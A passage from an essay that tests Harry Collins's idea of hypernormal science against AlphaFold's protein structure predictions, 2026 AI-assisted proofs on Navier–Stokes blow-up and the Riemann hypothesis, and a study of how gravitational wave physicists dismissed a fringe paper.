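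The 2023 paper limits its claim to particular domains and warns against treating all of molecular biology as hypernormal. It quotes the director of one research centre, who worried about competitors that sent all their laboratory work to outside firms, because small experiments are often the most interesting. Collins's essay calls all of molecular biology hypernormal. The paper's narrower claim is easier to defend, but it leaves open whether protein folding belongs to one of the hypernormal domains, and the paper does not discuss protein folding.

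### The protein folding problem

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The protein folding problem is to predict this shape from the sequence of amino acids alone. Biologists can also measure the shape, for example by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, but measuring a single protein can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that experimenters had determined the shapes of about 100,000 proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of billions.

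The problem suits a machine unusually well. Its input is a string of letters, and its output is a list of atomic positions. Experimenters deposit the structures they measure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which gives a program many solved examples to learn from. Every two years since 1994, the CASP contest (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested programs on structures not yet made public. Before CASP, developers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* notes that this risked biasing predictions toward the known answers.

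The contest also has an agreed score, GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the program places within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured positions, and the other terms use limits of 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. A program that places 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent of the amino acids within the four limits scores 83.75.

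These features attracted Google DeepMind, the company that built AlphaFold. CASP co-founder John Moult told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the company chose a problem "where they could show whether they succeeded or not in a clean way". That description fits Collins's idea of a closed space well. People had spent decades closing this space by agreeing how to measure structures, sharing them and designing a fair test.

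They had not agreed on how to make the predictions. Jumper and colleagues describe two approaches. Some researchers simulated the physical forces in the chain, but the calculations were too large and the models of the forces too inaccurate. Others compared related proteins from different organisms. *Starting at Go* explains that amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, even when they are far apart along the chain. A large collection of related sequences therefore contains clues about which parts of the protein are close together.

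### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that uses attention, the mechanism on which LLMs are built, but it is not an LLM. It makes each prediction in several steps.

- It starts with a table of related sequences from other organisms, lined up so that each column represents one position in the chain. It also receives measured structures of similar proteins, if there are any.
- It builds a second table with an entry for every pair of positions, recording how the two are likely to be arranged in space.
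- It passes information back and forth between the tables through 48 blocks of the network. Each pair's entry also has to fit with the others. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so the network updates each side of such a triangle using the other two.
- It then treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place. It may break the chain along the way, which lets it adjust every part at once.
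- It feeds the result back through the network several times, and estimates how reliable its prediction is for each amino acid.

DeepMind's researchers trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank to reduce the error in its predicted atomic positions. They also hid some of the letters in the related sequences and had the network fill them in, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. Finally, they had a trained version predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and used its most confident predictions as extra training examples.

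In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. *Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction* gives its median GDT score as 92.4. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

Jumper and colleagues explain that the network learned to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. This supports Collins, because the network works to a standard that experimenters had already set. But *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that computed structures have sometimes helped experimenters correct minor errors in their own results. In the 2024 contest, an assessor compared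 computed structures with measured ones and suggested improvements to three of the measured structures. BACON had no way to question its data, but these predictions help people question theirs, at least where a field already has good standards.

### Structure prediction in 2026

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that the contest's predictions for single proteins barely improved between 2022 and 2024, and they think most are already as close to the measured structures as the measurements' uncertainty allows. Programs have also become much better at predicting complexes, in which several proteins fit together. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, the share of complexes for which at least one entry succeeded rose from 31 percent in 2020 to 90 percent in 2022.

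Randolph reported in August 2026 that DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, after AlphaFold had made more than 200 million predictions. Other groups continue the work. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes a much larger open atlas of structures made with a program called ESMFold2.

The 2024 results also showed several weaknesses. Predictions were poor for three of the eight complexes involving antibodies or similar molecules, probably because the two partners had not evolved together, which left no correlated changes for the programs to learn from. The programs were bad at predicting how strongly a potential drug binds to a protein. Their best ranking of the compounds had a correlation of only 0.42 with the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match, and giving them the measured structures did not help. They also did badly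 on RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and on molecules that change shape.

CASP (2026) designed its latest round around weaknesses of this kind. According to the Xinhua article *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026), a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first for both single proteins and immune complexes. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their results. The ranking does not show how close the system's predictions came to the measured structures.

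### Salutes and greetings

Even hypernormal science depends on tacit knowledge, so Collins has to explain how machines can do it if they cannot be socialised. He uses a distinction he developed with Martin Kusch between two kinds of action.

Collins and Thorne illustrate the difference between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions with a salute and a greeting. A soldier salutes by making the same movement each time, so Collins calls saluting a mimeomorphic action. A greeting is a polimorphic action, because the right words and gestures depend on who is meeting whom and where. Someone who greeted everybody in the same way would sometimes seem to be joking, hostile or mad. In *The Shape of Actions*, Collins and Kusch use the examples of swinging a golf club and writing a love letter. A machine that knows nothing about society can still reproduce a fixed movement, so it can mimic some mimeomorphic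 actions.

This explains the automation of laboratory work well. A technician with a pipette tries to do the same thing every time, and a robot can do it instead. Collins, de Vries and Bijker (1997), in *Ways of Going On*, add that some mimeomorphic actions are too complicated to mechanise, which is different from requiring socialisation. Better engineering can overcome the complexity. Collins could therefore say that computers failed to solve protein folding for fifty years because it was complicated, and that social knowledge would not have helped.

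The distinction fits AlphaFold less well than it fits a pipetting robot. AlphaFold did not copy a fixed routine that biologists used to find protein structures. Experimenters measure the structures, and the network reaches the same results by a different method. Protein folding resembles a salute only in that what counts as correct does not vary with the social setting.

LLMs pose a more serious difficulty. The 1997 paper held that machines cannot mimic polimorphic actions at all, but LLMs now write passable love letters and adjust a greeting to its recipient. Collins therefore can't rely on the distinction alone to argue that machines are limited to hypernormal science. He also needs his claim that expert groups share a kind of understanding that LLMs do not get from text.

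### Could a machine's success count against Collins?

There is some reason to suspect that Collins calls a field hypernormal only because a machine has succeeded in it. Collins and his co-authors say they arrived at the idea while trying to reconcile the importance of tacit knowledge with the automation they saw in biology. They also treat enthusiasm for automation as a strong sign that a science has hypernormal domains. But if automation is the evidence that a field is hypernormal, hypernormality cannot also explain why the field was automated.

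The timing doesn't help Collins either, since the 2023 paper came out three years after AlphaFold 2's victory. But the paper draws on an older description of molecular biology. Andrew Bartlett, another co-author, had studied the routine work of the Human Genome Project in a 2008 thesis and called it "extraordinarily normal science".

Checking only the first five stages beforehand, and leaving out the later ones in which firms and machines take over, removes the circularity. This means asking whether laboratories share a manual, whether a newcomer can soon produce measurements that others accept, whether referees question the measurements or only the conclusions drawn from them, and whether colleagues can swap jobs.

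Judged by these questions, protein structure prediction before 2020 is an awkward case for Collins. Researchers agreed on the task and the score, but they used competing methods and needed new ideas as well as more time and money. By the five stages, then, this was a normal science, and a machine transformed it. Collins's best reply is that DeepMind's scientists did the creative part by designing the network, which then did the set puzzle of turning sequences into structures. This is a good reply about AlphaFold, but "hypernormal" must then describe a task rather than a field. The reply would also fail for a machine that devised such a method by itself.

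Two neighbouring fields show what the definition predicts.

| | Single proteins | RNA | Molecules that change shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement on the task | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| Agreement on what counts as a correct answer | Yes | Largely | Often not |
| Measured examples | Very many | Few | Few |
| Predictions in 2024 | Close to experiment | Poor without a similar known structure | Mostly poor |

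RNA prediction is nearly as closed a task as protein prediction. Assessors compare a predicted structure with a measured one and can use the same GDT score. Yet in 2024 the best neural networks did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank released just 116 RNA-only structures that year. This is consistent with Collins's argument, because he regards hypernormality as necessary but not sufficient for turning research into routine. His account implies that machines could master RNA prediction once they have enough data, without anyone first inventing new concepts.

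Scientists are less sure what a correct prediction would be for molecules that change shape. Experimenters had observed two shapes for one piece of RNA from HIV, and the closest prediction lay between them. That prediction may have been a mistake or a real shape that nobody had yet observed. In another test, on a flexible link between two parts of a bacterial protein, the predictions that best fitted one kind of measurement did not rank highly on another, and none of the 35 entries came close to matching both.

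Machines struggle here, as Collins would expect. But they also have few examples of these molecules to learn from, so their failure does not show whether the obstacle is disagreement or lack of data. Separating the two would require a field with plenty of data and little agreement.

Tasks can also become closed over time, even in the field Collins studies. Physicists took decades to learn how to calculate the gravitational waves from two black holes spiraling together. The work then became routine, and by the time of the first detection they had a bank of about 250,000 calculated signals. Collins and his co-authors expect growing computer power to create more opportunities of this kind. On their account, then, machines should be able to do a growing share of science, although scientists will keep opening new questions.

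Collins can avoid the charge of circularity by naming in advance fields that have not reached the fifth stage and accepting that a machine could prove him wrong in them. The strongest counterexample would be a machine that changed what specialists in such a field count as data or as a result. A hypothesis from an AI system would also count if it led the specialists to make such a change.

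## The Navier–Stokes proof and the choice of problem

DeepMind's researchers designed AlphaFold's method, but on 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a result for which machines had worked out the method too. About 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Collins, whose essay came out days later, could easily reply that proving a stated theorem is a task in a closed space, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, and that people had told the agents which theorem to prove. But the choice of theorem soon became controversial, because some specialists thought OpenAI had solved the wrong version of the problem.

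### The equations and the four options

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, the official statement of the problem, which dates from 2000, gives them in a form equivalent to this:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∆u − ∇p + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity, or internal friction. The first equation is Newton's second law for a small piece of fluid. The left side is the piece's acceleration, and the right side is the sum of friction, pressure and f, an external force such as gravity. The second equation means that the fluid is incompressible. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

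A solution "blows up" if the velocity grows without limit as time approaches some finite moment. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations had stopped describing the fluid. Mathematicians already knew that a flow in two dimensions never blows up. They also knew that a gentle enough flow in three dimensions never blows up, and that any smooth three-dimensional flow (one without jumps or kinks) stays smooth for at least a short time. They didn't know whether it stays smooth forever.

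Fefferman let solvers prove any one of four statements:

- A: without an external force, every smooth starting flow in infinite space stays smooth forever.
- B: the same holds for flows that repeat in space, like a wallpaper pattern.
- C: in infinite space, there is a smooth starting flow and a smooth external force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever.
- D: the same as C, for flows that repeat in space.

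A and C could both be true, because A sets the force to zero while C lets the solver choose it. Fefferman offered a choice of statements to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while "retaining the heart of the problem". OpenAI's agents proved C, and D follows from the same construction.

### A vortex, a ring of pulses and a specially built force

Being allowed to choose the force seems to make the problem easy. One could take any flow that blows up, calculate the force the equations would need to produce it, and call that f:

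f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − ν∆u + ∇p

But C requires a force that stays smooth right through the moment of blow-up. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* explains that the separate terms on the right can all become infinite, so the flow has to make them cancel almost exactly. The proof runs to more than 160 pages and builds such a flow in stages:

- In the core, fluid spirals in towards a vertical axis and flows out along it, both up and down. It spins faster as it moves inward, as a skater does when she pulls in her arms.
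- Far from the axis, the fluid simply circles, more slowly at greater distances. This outer flow satisfies the equations without any force.
- The core and the outer flow do not fit together in the ring between them. Holding them together would take a force that grows without limit, which C forbids.
- The proof therefore adds pulses, which are small ripples in the ring. A tiny force starts each one. Neighbouring layers of fluid move at different speeds, which makes the pulse grow until viscosity damps it. The pulses carry momentum across the ring, and this replaces the part of the force that would have become infinite.
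- A series of corrections removes the remaining errors. The force that the finished flow needs is smooth.

The speed can become infinite while the energy stays finite because the fast core shrinks. Let τ be the time left before the blow-up and h a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. The core's radius is proportional to τ^(1/2), its height to τ^(1/2−h) and its speed to τ^(−1/2−h). Its energy is roughly its speed squared times its volume, so the energy is proportional to τ^(1/2−3h) and falls to zero. If h = 0.005, cutting the remaining time by a factor of 10,000 makes the core 100 times narrower and about 105 times faster, but leaves it with about 1/87 of its energy.

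According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents finished the proof 88 hours after the first of them started, having exchanged 2.7 million messages. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof by far the most important an AI model had found.

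### The earlier work on forced blow-up

Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had spent several years building blow-ups using an external force. Terence Tao (2026), a mathematician at UCLA, explained their strategy in a Mastodon post. They start with a flow and repeatedly add small, rapidly varying ripples in one place. The larger flow amplifies each ripple exponentially until that ripple dominates, just as they add the next, finer one.

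They had difficulty making the force smooth. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes their progress. Roughly speaking, their force for the Euler equations had one continuous derivative but not two. With a third mathematician, Zheng, they extended the construction to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations with much weaker friction. On 7 September Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that they had used AI to make the force completely smooth in the Euler case.

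Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with the approach that OpenAI's system used. This is true of the general plan, in which a smooth force starts small ripples and a larger flow amplifies them, but the mechanism seems to differ. In Tao's description of the earlier work, the ripples hardly affect the larger flow, whereas the pulses in OpenAI's proof are meant to change it. The OpenAI paper cites Daneri and Székelyhidi for that step, and its sixteen references include nothing by Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa.

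Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem and adopted his and Alpöge's method after hearing of their progress. OpenAI acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, but denies having seen or used their work.

### Did OpenAI solve the wrong problem?

Most specialists had been working on the equations without an external force. They wanted to know whether a fluid's own motion can make it blow up, and a proof that uses a carefully designed force does not settle that. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago: "The most important problem is unsolved." Córdoba disputed that a force is unnatural, saying "All fluids we know of are under some kind of external force".

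A theorem published that month strengthened the criticism. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations*, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol (2026) proved that a flow cannot blow up without a force if it has two features of OpenAI's construction: its core is perfectly symmetric around its axis, and the flow, averaged around the axis, stays within certain limits on how fast it can grow.

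Without a force, the flow before the blow-up is analytic, so its behaviour in any small region determines its behaviour everywhere nearby. Since the core is perfectly symmetric, the fluid around it must be too. That rules out the pulses, which vary around the ring. Constantin and his colleagues then show that a symmetric flow within those limits stays smooth. The argument also rules out any analytic force, such as uniform gravity. It does not rule out OpenAI's force, because that force is smooth but exactly zero outside a limited region, which no analytic force can be unless it is zero everywhere.

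The theorem covers only constructions with both features, so it is a little narrower than Howlett's conclusion that OpenAI's method can never solve the force-free problem. Someone might still try a slightly asymmetric core, but nobody can simply remove the force from this proof.

### Who chose the problem

Howlett also writes that the LLM "found and exploited a loophole" in the question. But according to OpenAI, its researchers assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so people directed the agents to the loophole.

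People made other choices too. The researchers first set the agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few easier ones. After about 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blow-up for the Euler equations without a force, the researchers decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the big problems and moved agents to it from the others. They also had a program collect the best ideas from each group and passed these to the other groups. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026), Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared this to a bumblebee's cross-pollination.

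This fits Collins's view well. The agents found a proof, but people decided what to prove, and other people decided whether it had been worth proving. The last decision is the most interesting for his theory because the official rules offered no basis for it. Anyone who knew only Fefferman's statement would have thought C as good as A. The specialists' preference for A was close to what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but mostly have not needed to.

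The case is weaker as evidence that an LLM could not have made this judgement. Nobody asked the agents which option mattered most. They could search a stored copy of the internet, where they would have found that most papers on the subject leave out the force. If the researchers had asked the agents to choose the most important version and the agents had chosen C, Collins would have a much better example.

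The criticism also proves less about machines than it may seem to, because the force-free problem is no more original than the forced one. It is option A in the same document, and mathematicians had been asking about it since Jean Leray's work in 1934. An LLM that solved it would also be solving a problem stated by people. Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem settled before 2026, proved a conjecture that Henri Poincaré had posed about a century earlier, and nobody thinks less of him for that. Most mathematicians work on problems that others posed, so requiring a new problem would exclude most of them from frontier research.

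Collins could answer that mathematicians make less obvious choices on the way to a proof. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa decided to pursue external forces when almost everyone else was leaving them out, and this probably mattered more to the result than the Clay Institute's list did. The agents also made such choices, since nobody told them to build a vortex with a ring of pulses, but they did so after people had pointed them to C.

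In August 2026 Claude, an Anthropic model, came closer to choosing its own subject. Jarred Sumner, an employee of the company, asked it to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Claude did not prove it, but according to Anthropic it found another result along the way, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. The paper, Claude (2026), lists the model as its author. It also states that Sumner guided the investigation and that the mathematicians Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge studied the result and "set it in context".

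Claude had to judge that an unrequested result was worth reporting, which is a small part of what researchers do when they choose problems. Its judgement was evidently good enough to interest two specialists, who still had to work out how the result related to earlier research. The example is therefore clearer evidence of a machine proposing a direction than of one deciding what a field should care about.

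### The force-free problem, two months later

Silvestre's "most important problem" was soon solved. On 20 November, Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster had made heavy use of AI to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without a force. They had checked this proof in Lean too. With Matei Coiculescu, they had also written a readable proof for the Euler equations.

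| | With a chosen force | Without a force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Euler (no friction) | Alpöge and Buckmaster with AI, September 2026 | OpenAI's agents, September 2026; readable proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu with AI, November 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's agents, September 2026 | Alpöge and Buckmaster with AI, November 2026 |

The new Navier–Stokes proof uses a computer to find an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao calls this method, which does not extend OpenAI's construction, one of the "expected paths" to the result. A route that specialists already had in mind was enough, although Howlett had written in September that removing the force would take a completely new idea.

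The episode shows why Collins's case should not rest on any particular problem that machines have not yet solved. In June 2026, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* on new results that seemed to favour a more human approach to these equations over AI. All four entries in the table followed within six months. However, the November proof is a better example of a person and a machine working together than of a machine working alone, and Buckmaster had long been an expert in the field.

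As of December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize, and OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim it. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute says its rules concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Mathematicians are still working towards that understanding. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) reworks OpenAI's construction of the vortex in a more readable form, and *Part II* (2026) does the same for the pulses.

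### Have the machines' proofs brought new concepts?

Mathematicians value famous problems partly for what they have to invent to solve them. Tao told The Straits Times that the Millennium problems are "lighthouses" that attract people's efforts, and he compared AI solutions to "having machines that can lift weights for you at the gym". The Clay Institute says it chose problems that challenge people to develop "new structures and methods". Such structures and methods are the nearest thing in mathematics to the new language that Collins thinks new science needs, so it makes sense to ask whether the machines' proofs contain any.

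Fefferman had thought that solving Navier–Stokes would probably need "some deep, new ideas". OpenAI's paper introduces a few terms, such as "heat exterior" for the outer part of the flow and "admissible stress cone" for the momentum that the pulses can carry. But these terms name parts of one construction and are made from words that specialists already used. The paper also lists earlier work on amplified waves and on using ripples to carry momentum. Its originality seems to lie in combining such ideas, which was hard enough that nobody had done it before.

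The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is harder to judge. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the points where the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. This gives the best possible limit on how irregularly the primes can be spread. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis and of a more general version, which he had found with Claude over several months. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

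Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a network of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other parts of mathematics. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who thinks that it draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Both remarks suggest that the proof relies heavily on existing concepts, though they don't rule out new ones. Two other number theorists, Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano, have discussed what new ideas in the proof might lead to. But McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard in *After the heroes*: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

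So it would be premature to say that the proof contains no new concepts. The code's only direct dependency is Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so many of the code's 17 million lines presumably spell out known theory that nobody had yet put into Lean. The rest may include a definition that much of the proof depends on and that no mathematician has ever considered. If so, people will have to find it and see why it matters before they can use it to talk about primes.

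Mathematicians nevertheless accepted the theorem within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement and that the proof passed checks by several independent programs. Buzzard had published these four tests eight days earlier. Collins holds that scientists accept results by largely tacit standards, but here the standards for correctness were explicit enough for people to apply them to a proof that none of them understood. This supports his claim that mathematics is a closed space, although mathematicians made it closed by building Mathlib and agreeing on how to test what a machine produces.

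According to Torres, OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. That total indicates how much machines can now prove, but not whether they invent useful concepts. A better measure for Collins's purposes would be whether mathematicians take definitions that first appeared in a machine's proof and use them in papers on other subjects because the definitions help them think. If they did, the machine would have contributed to the language of the field.

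## The gravitational wave paper that physicists chose not to read

Physicists receive far more papers than they can read and have to dismiss most of them at a glance. They have no explicit tests for deciding whether a paper deserves their time, like those the Lean and Mathlib communities ran on the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis before mathematicians accepted it. Collins thinks physicists rely instead on tacit knowledge that they pick up from one another, and that LLMs lack it. His main evidence is a small survey of gravitational wave physicists, which he published as *Rejecting knowledge claims inside and outside science* (2014).

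### Ten physicists and a paper about LIGO

Late in 2010 a physicist whom Collins calls John Clapham sent him a paper from the journal *Progress in Physics*. LIGO's detectors are interferometers, which send laser light along two long arms and compare the beams when they return. A passing gravitational wave changes the lengths of the arms by slightly different amounts. The light travels through a vacuum, but Clapham argued that the effect would appear only if the light travelled through a material. If he was right, the billion-dollar international project could never have worked.

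Clapham wrote from the physics department of an established university, and his paper had the usual equations and figures. "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," one gravitational wave physicist told Collins.

Collins emailed the paper and a list of questions to a dozen physicists in the field. He said he was not interested in whether the argument was valid, and asked them to treat the paper as if a colleague had sent it during ordinary email chat. Ten replied, most of them senior figures or leading theorists. *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, the working-paper version of the study, contains their answers.

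| | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had heard of the journal | 2 | 8 |
| Had heard of the author | 1 | 9 |
| Had heard of the paper | 0 | 10 |
| Had heard of related papers by the author | 1 | 9 |
| Would study the paper further | 0 | 10 |
| Would ask someone else's opinion | 2 | 8 |

Ten people are a small sample, but Collins argues that this hardly matters in a close community because each member expresses a shared view. He says the tone of the replies was clear after the first two. His argument is reasonable for a unanimous verdict on one paper, but it doesn't show how much the same physicists would agree about a borderline one.

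Collins wanted to know how outsiders could judge such papers. In 1999 the South African president, Thabo Mbeki, urged members of parliament to read the online literature about the dangers of AZT, a drug that reduces the risk of a mother passing HIV to her child. Some papers did allege serious dangers, but specialists had stopped taking them seriously. Collins uses the term "primary source knowledge" for what a diligent outsider can learn from scientific papers without knowing how specialists regard them. In his view, an LLM is in much the same position as Mbeki's parliamentarians.

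### Eight reasons for not reading it

Collins listed eight reasons for ignoring Clapham's paper, and he and Thorne reuse the list in their argument about LLMs. The first reason is Collins's own explanation of how physicists come to read some things and ignore others. The other seven come from the replies.

| Reason | What a program could find in text | What it might lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training in the field has directed attention elsewhere | What the field reads and cites | The training itself, which requires membership |
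| Tacit aspects of style | Unusual patterns of words | A sense of which oddities matter |
| Never heard of the journal | How often the field cites it | Very little |
| Never heard of the author | How often the field cites him | What colleagues say about him in private |
| Never came across this paper or similar ones by him | Citations of his papers | Whether anyone has discussed them |
| Author has accomplished little | His publications and their influence | Standards for judging them |
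| Journal and paper keep citing the same few people | The share of such citations | A threshold for too many |
| Attacks on relativity are past their "sell-by date" | The topic, and the experiments against it | Very little |

Collins and Thorne are less generous to the program. They accept that somebody could turn the seventh reason into an index of self-citation, but doubt anyone would know where to set the limit. One physicist pointed out to Collins that Collins's paper cited its own author about as heavily as Clapham's did. Collins and Thorne regard the remaining judgements as tacit.

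Collins supports this by using himself as a test case. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he could not conclude anything from this because he is not a physicist and did not know which journals and authors a physicist would normally have heard of. He could use only the eighth reason with any confidence. An experienced physicist from another field searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags".

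This is good evidence that an outsider can't easily judge such a paper, but weaker evidence that a program can't. If a program can count how many physicists' papers cite the journal, it can do without knowledge of what physicists ought to have heard of. Some of the ten made similar checks. One looked up Clapham's publications and found none in the past decade in a journal he trusted. Another skimmed the journal's website and noticed that the same few authors filled most issues.

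The list also understates the role of physics in the replies. Several respondents said that Clapham ignored experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction, or that his effects would already have shown up in other experiments. Physicists have published those experiments, so an LLM can learn about them from the literature. Only the first reason strictly requires membership of the group, and it explains how physicists acquire the other seven. Membership may still matter when deciding how much weight to give each reason.

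### What arXiv's filter caught and missed

Computers already do some of this sorting. Physicists post most of their papers on arXiv, a public server, before journals publish them. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Reyes-Galindo and Ginsparg, 2017) describes the filters that check each submission. One compares the paper's technical vocabulary with that of existing research communities. Another checks only the author's use of very common words, which also distinguishes members of a scientific community from outsiders. Human moderators then look at the papers that the filters flag.

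Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, checked the filters against a year of the moderators' decisions. The moderators had rejected 537 of 55,667 physics submissions, and the filters flagged 88 percent of the rejected papers they could process. They also flagged 91 percent of the papers that moderators moved to "general physics", a low-status category. A full assessment of the filters would also need the number of good papers they flagged by mistake.

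The filters would have flagged Clapham's paper. So a program much simpler than an LLM, which only counts words, can pick out Collins's original example as suspect.

Collins and his co-authors then chose four papers that were technically competent but that specialists did not take seriously. The filters did not mark any of them as fringe work. One was by Joseph Weber, who founded the search for gravitational waves but whose claims to have detected them lost credibility around 1975. In 1996 he reported a link between pulses in his detector and bursts of gamma rays. The result would have deserved a Nobel Prize if correct, but when Collins asked around the field a few years later, he found no one who had read the paper. Another paper reported signals from a 1987 supernova. Under the accepted theory of the detectors, the source would have had to turn 2,400 times the Sun's mass entirely into gravitational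 waves to produce them.

These papers are much better evidence for Collins than Clapham's. Their wording doesn't reveal their poor reputation, so a reader has to know the history of the people and the dispute. But an LLM could now find that history, partly because Collins has written about Weber at length. A fair test would use a recent paper whose poor reputation nobody has yet described in print.

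Reyes-Galindo (2016), in *Automating the Horae*, interviewed five of arXiv's moderators about how they judge papers. They mostly relied on quick clues such as familiar names, standard topics and suitable references, and read very few papers in full. One, who had also edited a journal for more than ten years, said he had developed a "neural network" that spots bad papers quickly. If his skill comes from seeing thousands of examples, a machine might learn much of it from the same examples. It is harder to learn who belongs to the community. Ginsparg told Reyes-Galindo that the community consists of "the people we know and respect and the people they refer to us", and much of that respect never appears in print.

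### Would statistics rule out new ideas?

Collins and Thorne admit that an LLM might "stumble on" criteria like the physicists' by reading, because the written record makes fringe claims improbable. They object that physicists would not want to replace their own judgment of relevance with a statistical measure of salience, or prominence in the literature. A brilliant new idea and a hopeless old one may both have almost no papers supporting them. A program that dismissed everything below some level of prominence would dismiss both, and it would treat the most radical ideas worst.

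Physicists make exceptions. When Weber claimed that his detectors were far more sensitive than accepted theory allowed, other physicists gave the idea what Collins calls a run for its money before rejecting it, because he had earned their respect. They also know that their shortcuts are risky. One of the ten who turned down Clapham's paper mentioned "the risk in missing an unknown Einstein".

The argument is sound against a crude rule based on prominence, but Collins and Thorne go too far in saying that statistical criteria would rule out all innovation. ArXiv's filters are statistical, and they accepted Weber's extraordinary 1996 claim because they compare a paper's vocabulary with a community's without checking whether its conclusions are popular. An LLM can also consider who is making a claim and what evidence supports it. Several of the physicists' own reasons were measures of prominence,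 and an unknown author in an unknown journal starts at a disadvantage with them too.

Their objection is strongest when an idea is expressed in unfamiliar language. A filter that checks for a community's usual words is most likely to flag that sort of paper, and Collins thinks frontier science depends on new language.

### A black hole too heavy for LIGO

Collins and colleagues tested LLMs on gravitational waves in their 2026 paper on the erosion of science understanding. They told the models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling together, and that astronomers were searching for the expected burst of light and other radiation. They then asked the models to write up the finding for a physics journal.

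The prompt contained two deliberate mistakes. Its neutron star was heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, the limit beyond which a neutron star would collapse, and only one or two of the models noticed this. None noticed that the black hole was too heavy for LIGO.

The second mistake takes only a short calculation to find. As two bodies spiral together, the frequency of their gravitational waves rises until they reach the last stable orbit, after which they plunge into each other. For a black hole that does not spin and a much lighter companion, the frequency at that point is

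f = c³ / (6^(3/2) π G M) ≈ 4,400 Hz × (mass of the Sun / M)

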